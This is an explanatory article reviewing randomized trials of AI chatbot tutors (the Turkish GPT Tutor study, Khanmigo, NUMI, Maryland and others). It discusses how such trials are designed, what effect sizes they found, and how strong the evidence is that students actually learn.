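Real students may learn nothing from a tutor even if teachers prefer its replies and simulated students do well with it. Trials with real students can determine whether they learn, but results so far differ widely. In one trial, grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations after students got access to a chatbot. In another, students learned about twice as much from a physics lesson with an AI tutor as from a class. Much of the difference comes from what each team compared the tutor with, when it tested the students, and how much the students used the tutor.

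### What a sound trial needs

Suppose Ines's school offers a chatbot for practising brackets and finds that students who used it score higher than students who didn't. Keen students were probably more likely to use it, and they would have scored higher anyway, so the school should choose who gets the chatbot by lottery. Drawing whole classes in the lottery makes students less likely to share the chatbot with the comparison group, but 30 classes of 30 students give a much less precise result than 900 students assigned one by one, because everyone in a class has the same teacher.

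The school then has to test students without the chatbot. Ines may get ten equations right with it open because it supplied the hard step in each one. The test should also come at least a week later, since she may forget by the next lesson what she could do a few minutes after practice. It needs to include problems of a kind she didn't practise, such as a word problem that leads to an equation with brackets, to check whether she can apply what she learned to new material (what researchers call transfer).

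A test of a chatbot tutor needs a strong alternative for comparison, because almost any extra practice helps students and doing better than no practice proves little. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a post by a company that assesses students' writing, argues that a tutor built on a language model has to improve on textbooks and older tutoring software as well as on human tutors, partly because the older tools make almost no errors. The strictest comparison is with the same software with the AI switched off, because any difference in learning then comes from the AI.

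Finally, the trial has to be large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of d standard deviations (SD), each group needs about 16/d² students, which is about 180 for a gain of 0.3 SD and 1,600 for 0.1 SD. The groups need to be larger if the school assigns whole classes to them instead of individual students.

### How large a gain to expect

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average gain from human tutoring at roughly 0.3 SD, among the largest of any school programme. Intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year. They put the usual gain from mathematics practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD and report similar averages for older intelligent tutoring systems.

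| Kind of help | Typical gain | Where it would move a student from the middle of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring | about 0.3 SD | 62nd percentile |
| Practice software | 0.05 to 0.20 SD | 52nd to 58th percentile |

Corbett's figure of 1 SD for Cognitive Tutor's step-by-step checking is far above either range. Gains also depend on how closely the test matches what a program teaches, so 0.1 SD on a state mathematics exam can be more impressive than 0.3 SD on three questions that resemble the practice problems.

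### When practice scores mislead

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned 50 classes to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT of 2023. The third had GPT Tutor, the same model with a prompt designed to protect learning. All the students then took an exam without AI.

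| | Practice score, compared with textbooks and notes | Exam score, compared with textbooks and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

These are percentages of the comparison group's score. If that group had averaged 30 out of 100 both in practice and on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged 44 in practice and 25 on the exam, and the GPT Tutor group 68 and about 30. Both chatbots would have seemed to help if judged by practice scores alone.

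Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own. GPT Tutor's prompt told the model to give hints and hold back the answer, but it also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had none of these in its prompt, and it answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Its students may have learned less because they copied answers, because many of the answers were wrong, or both. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed a fourth group whose chatbot had the solutions but gave them out freely.

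It is also unclear why GPT Tutor produced no gain on the exam. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them answers. But their practice scores were more than twice as high as the comparison group's, which suggests that they used it a good deal. Perhaps the hints left students too little to work out, as asking Ines for 3 times 4 would.

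A later experiment shows that free access doesn't always do harm. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam in which good results earned them money. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the textbook material. Students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read on their own first.

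This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Turkish one, because Fischer and colleagues restricted when students could use the tutor, whereas Bastani and colleagues restricted what it would tell them. The tasks also differed, since the university students were studying a text for a later exam and had no set of practice problems that the tutor could solve for them.

### An AI lesson against a good class

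*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Kestin, Miller and colleagues, reports the most favourable result, from a physics course at Harvard. Half the students had an active-learning lesson in class, with problem-solving and discussion, while the other half worked at home with a tutor the team had built on GPT-4 for the course. The groups swapped the following week. Students' gains were about twice as large with the AI tutor.

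In this crossover design, each student has results under both conditions, so a student's general ability can't explain the difference. *A re-analysis* of the team's published data shows that every student took a pre-test and a post-test in each condition. The comparison condition was also strong, because active learning usually works better than lectures.

But the trial covered just two lessons, and students took the post-test immediately. According to KQED, the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the trial doesn't show how much students would use the tutor on their own. The home lesson also differed from the class in setting, pace and who students worked with. The result is good evidence that a carefully prepared AI lesson can teach new material quickly to strong students, but weaker evidence about tutoring in the usual sense. Kestin told KQED that current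 AI is poor at anything that requires knowing a lot about a person, such as what a student has already learned.

Two trials in West Africa also found large gains. Oreopoulos and Low report that students in eleven Ghanaian schools who had two sessions a week with Rori, the WhatsApp mathematics tutor, gained about 0.36 SD. The sessions were extra mathematics practice, so some of the gain may have come from the added time.

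In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind tested Guided Learning, the study mode in Gemini, for eight weeks with 1,763 students at 12 junior secondary schools. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) reports a gain in mathematics of 0.258 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already the strongest gained most. If that pattern holds elsewhere, such a tutor would raise the average but widen the gap between strong and weak students. Google was again testing its own product, though it had registered its trial plan in advance.

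### Two years of Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low ran the longest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools, at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. They tested Khanmigo, which Khan Academy launched in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4. Khanmigo responds with hints and questions instead of answers. Students who are behind in mathematics at these schools already attend daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades at each school to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teacher-led practice and other software.

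The test was the district's own benchmark exam, so it didn't favour the software. Scores rose by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised most. Some students left the remedial sessions as they improved, which lowers the average gain. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a student who took part for the whole second year.

These are typical results for practice software, and the AI may have contributed little to them. *Turning Errors into Successes* cites an estimate of about 0.10 SD for Khan Academy without generative AI at the same level of use. The trial can't separate the AI's effect from Khan Academy's, because students who got Khanmigo also got Khan Academy exercises, which the software matched to their latest test scores, and about 30 extra minutes a week of practice on Khan Academy.

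The message records from the second year help to explain the modest gain. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were clicks on suggested prompts or were one or two words long, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

Lack of access can't explain the low use, because the software was free, the sessions were compulsory, a teacher was present, and the tutor was one click away. A student like Ines may not ask for help because she thinks that 6x + 4 is right, or because she can't put her confusion into words. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders called the tutor "a non-event" for most students. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, and it later redesigned the software so that Khanmigo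 starts up during practice without the student having to ask a question. Most of the trial came before these changes, so it can't show whether they help.

The programme cost about $15 per student per year, far less than human tutoring. A district might reasonably buy it for the practice alone, but the trial gives no reason to expect the chatbot to add much when students have to start the conversation.

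### The same software with and without AI

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues ran a second experiment in the same district that isolates the effect of the AI much better. In March 2026, more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice program the team had built for the experiment. The software randomly assigned each student to a version with or without an AI tutor. Both versions had the same videos and exercises. After a mistake, students without AI saw a worked solution, while those with AI usually went through the solution step by step with the tutor. The AI version also offered a hint about the first step, phrased as a question with two possible answers.

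The software also randomly assigned half the students to a stricter rule, under which they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before continuing. The others could move on sooner. The researchers expected the tutor to help more under the strict rule, because students who can't skip a problem have a reason to understand their mistake.

About a week later, the students took a four-question test without the software. Two questions covered the topic they had practised, and two covered a topic that the software had assigned to other students. This let the researchers check whether any advantage came from the practice itself.

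The rule worked during practice. Among students without AI, those under the rule answered 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, and the share who got three correct answers in a row was 28.7 percentage points higher. But they did no better a week later. One explanation is luck, since a student who gets half the questions right will answer three in a row correctly after 14 attempts on average (2 + 4 + 8), even without learning anything.

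The result is also a reason to be careful with knowledge tracing, because the program counts brackets as mastered once Ines gets three right answers in a row. A developer who uses such a threshold should check it against a test given a week or more later.

Among students under the strict rule, the AI tutor raised the chance of a correct answer right after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. With the tutor, they needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer.

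A week later, 40.2% of the students who had both the tutor and the rule correctly answered the question about the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those who had the rule alone. The groups did equally well on the matching question from the other topic. The gap of about 3 points is small, but practising the exercise at all raised scores by only about 4 points. If the tutor made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 6.5% of the time, just outside the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also chose to focus on this exercise because almost everyone reached it, while students with AI worked more slowly and often had less time for the second one.

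The tutor may do better than this when the software runs well. Heavy use slowed the website early in the week, which affected the AI version most. Results were somewhat better in the faster sessions. Still, a single class period and a four-question test can't show what months of use would do. Oreopoulos told the education think tank FutureEd that he didn't want to present the result as proof that AI will be a "game changer".

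### Questions after every mistake

Michael Asher, Meng Cao and Paulo Carvalho of Carnegie Mellon University asked what a tutor should do after a student makes a mistake. For *Turning Errors into Successes*, published in November 2026, they recruited 400 American adults online who had all failed to write an equation for a fence along a river. Each person tried three similar problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

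The researchers randomly assigned people to four kinds of feedback. The first group saw only the correct equation. The second also saw a general explanation, and the third saw both plus a comment from Gemini 3.5 Flash on their own error. The fourth discussed each mistake with a tutor built on the same model, with the solution and instructions to ask guiding questions in its prompt. If the person had not found the equation after six replies, the tutor gave it. Everyone then took a test that included harder versions of the three problems.

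| Feedback | Score on the harder versions | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 48% | 6.8 |
| General explanation and comment on the person's error | 42% | 7.3 |
| Guiding questions from the tutor | 54% | 13.3 |

People who answered the tutor's questions scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two explanation groups. The researchers had predicted no benefit in their registered plan, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result. With the tutor's help, people corrected 64% of their mistakes, and they found the session less frustrating although it took nearly twice as long.

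The evidence is still thin. The p-value was 0.048, just under the 0.05 threshold, and with groups of this size, a real gain of 0.24 SD would produce a significant result only about half the time. The advantage over the general explanation alone was 6 points. The tutor also made no difference on a problem about a fence with a missing side, which nobody had practised, or on one that combined several features. People took the test right after practising, so it is unknown whether the gain would have lasted a week.

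The most important missing test is a comparison with equal time. People who saw explanations finished in about seven minutes and could have done several more problems in the remaining six. Asher and colleagues expect students with large gaps in their knowledge to learn more from the tutor than from explanations in the same amount of time, but they haven't tested this. They also point out that developers could write guiding questions in advance for common mistakes, as the makers of older tutors did. The tutor cost about 12 cents per person, which is cheap for a school but expensive for a platform with millions of daily users.

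The contrast with Khanmigo suggests that it matters a great deal whether the tutor or the student starts the conversation. Asher's tutor and NUMI's both stepped in after a mistake, whereas Khanmigo mostly waited for a question. Differences in age, subject, length and pay could also explain the results. A direct test would give one group a tutor that steps in and another group the same tutor, available only when they click a button.

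### A university trial in which grades fell

The worst result comes from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomized within each group so that half the instructors got a study assistant for their course website. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and retrieved passages from the course material.

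Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university. The researchers suggest that the assistant may have displaced activities that help students learn.

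Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, disputes this in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). He notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it just once. With so few users, the assistant should have had almost no effect on the average grade. If it lowered grades only by harming its users, and 15% of students in these sections used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

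The assistant also did little tutoring. It had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of the term. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, another version of the paper, reports that almost three quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

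If the drop is real, something other than use of the assistant must therefore explain most of it. Instructors who got the assistant may have changed their courses, for example by setting fewer online activities, which would have lowered recorded participation for all their students. Students may have taken the official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. The drop could also be due to chance, because the researchers randomly assigned 30 instructors rather than 2,379 individual students. Instructors often mark their own students, so a few strict markers in one group could shift the average grade noticeably. When the researchers included all the courses, the drop in grades was 0.29 SD and was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

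Bartanen's objections are strong enough that schools shouldn't cite this trial as evidence that AI tutors harm learning. It is better evidence that adding a chatbot to a course website doesn't get students to use it. A smaller trial of a similar retrieval-based tutor in a university marketing course, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, found no significant difference in students' performance, confidence or interest.

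Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also took part in a study with a better result. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the two. In the second study, schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered about 6,000 middle-school students a practice website called Goblins, whose AI tutor can talk, draw on a whiteboard and speak Spanish. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end mathematics test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

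The study didn't use random assignment, and the students who practised more may have been more motivated. Its gain therefore can't be compared directly with the result of the Maryland trial. The more useful finding is that half the students reached two problems a week, when often only about 5% of students use educational software as its makers recommend. Barshay suggests that having teachers choose the problems helped. But only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, a common target for such software.

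### Which failure each trial tested

A developer who wants to know what to fix first needs trials that change one thing at a time. Most of the trials covered here instead compared a whole tutoring package with something quite different.

| Trial | What differed between the groups | What the trial can show about the three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school, GPT Tutor against GPT Base | Checked solutions, notes on common mistakes, instruction to give hints | The combined effect of fewer false statements and fewer leaked answers |
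| Harvard physics | AI lesson at home instead of a class | Nothing about any one failure |
| Khanmigo | Khan Academy, exercises matched to test scores, a tutor that withholds answers | Nothing about any one failure |
| NUMI | Help from an AI tutor instead of a worked solution | Whether guided help beats showing the answer |
| *Turning Errors into Successes* | Guiding questions instead of explanations | Whether guided help beats showing the answer |
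| Maryland | Access to a study assistant | Very little, because few students used it |
| Taipei Python course | Problems that a program chose for each student | Whether tracking the student's progress helps |

The Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues is the only one in the table that isolates the effect of keeping a record of what a student knows. The two trials that isolate the effect of guided help both found modest gains on material students had practised and none on other material.

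None of these trials varied the tutor's accuracy alone, and the experiments that planted errors tested learners only during practice or soon after it.

One trial could test two remedies at once. Bastani's design would need two separate random assignments, one for whether the chatbot's prompt includes a checked solution and one for whether the chatbot withholds the answer. Every student in the resulting four groups would count towards both comparisons. To detect a gain of 0.1 SD from either remedy, the trial would need about 3,200 students in total, no more than a trial of one remedy alone.

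Testing whether one remedy makes the other work better requires about four times as many students for an effect of the same size, or almost 13,000 in this example. This helps explain why NUMI, with just over 6,000 students, could not establish whether the tutor works better under the three-in-a-row rule.

Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI tool called Tutor CoPilot suggested replies to human tutors while they taught. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, with the largest gains among students of the less skilled tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. This supports the idea that withholding answers helps, although the suggestions may have improved the tutoring in other ways too.

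### How strong the evidence is

Adak and colleagues rank the 88 studies in their audit by the strongest claim about learners that each one can support.

| Level | What the study shows | Studies for which this is the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A part of the tutor works, or its replies are accurate | 12 |
| 2 | The teaching looks good to judges | 49 |
| 3 | Students or simulated students behave differently or do better on a task | 17 |
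| 4 | Real students learn more | 9 |
| 5 | Real students can apply the learning to new material or still have it later | 1 |

Only the 10 studies at levels 4 and 5 measured learning in real students. Many of the other 78 were about learner models, simulated students or automatic graders and never set out to measure learning, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. Measuring learning matters more for the 62 studies with an explicit teaching policy, and 10 of them did so.

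The audit stopped at the end of August 2026, so it doesn't include the Maryland trial or *Turning Errors into Successes*. *Turning Errors into Successes* would probably rank at level 4, because its participants took the test immediately and showed no gain on problems they hadn't practised. NUMI's test a week later is the kind of evidence level 5 requires, though its result fell just short of the usual threshold.

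Adak and colleagues stress that the levels rank claims, not the quality of the research. A careful comparison of tutors' replies by teachers can be more trustworthy than a poorly run trial. In Maryland, the researchers measured the grades of more than 2,000 real students, but we can learn little about tutoring from the result. Adak and colleagues also mention Ruffle&Riley, a system in which two chatbots work through a lesson script with the student. Students found it more engaging than reading the material, but they did not score significantly higher on a test soon afterwards.

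Readers can use the levels to identify what a developer measured to support a claim. An advertisement for GPT Tutor could truthfully have reported that students scored 127% higher in practice than students with a textbook, which is level 3 evidence, but they showed no gain on the exam, which is level 4 evidence.
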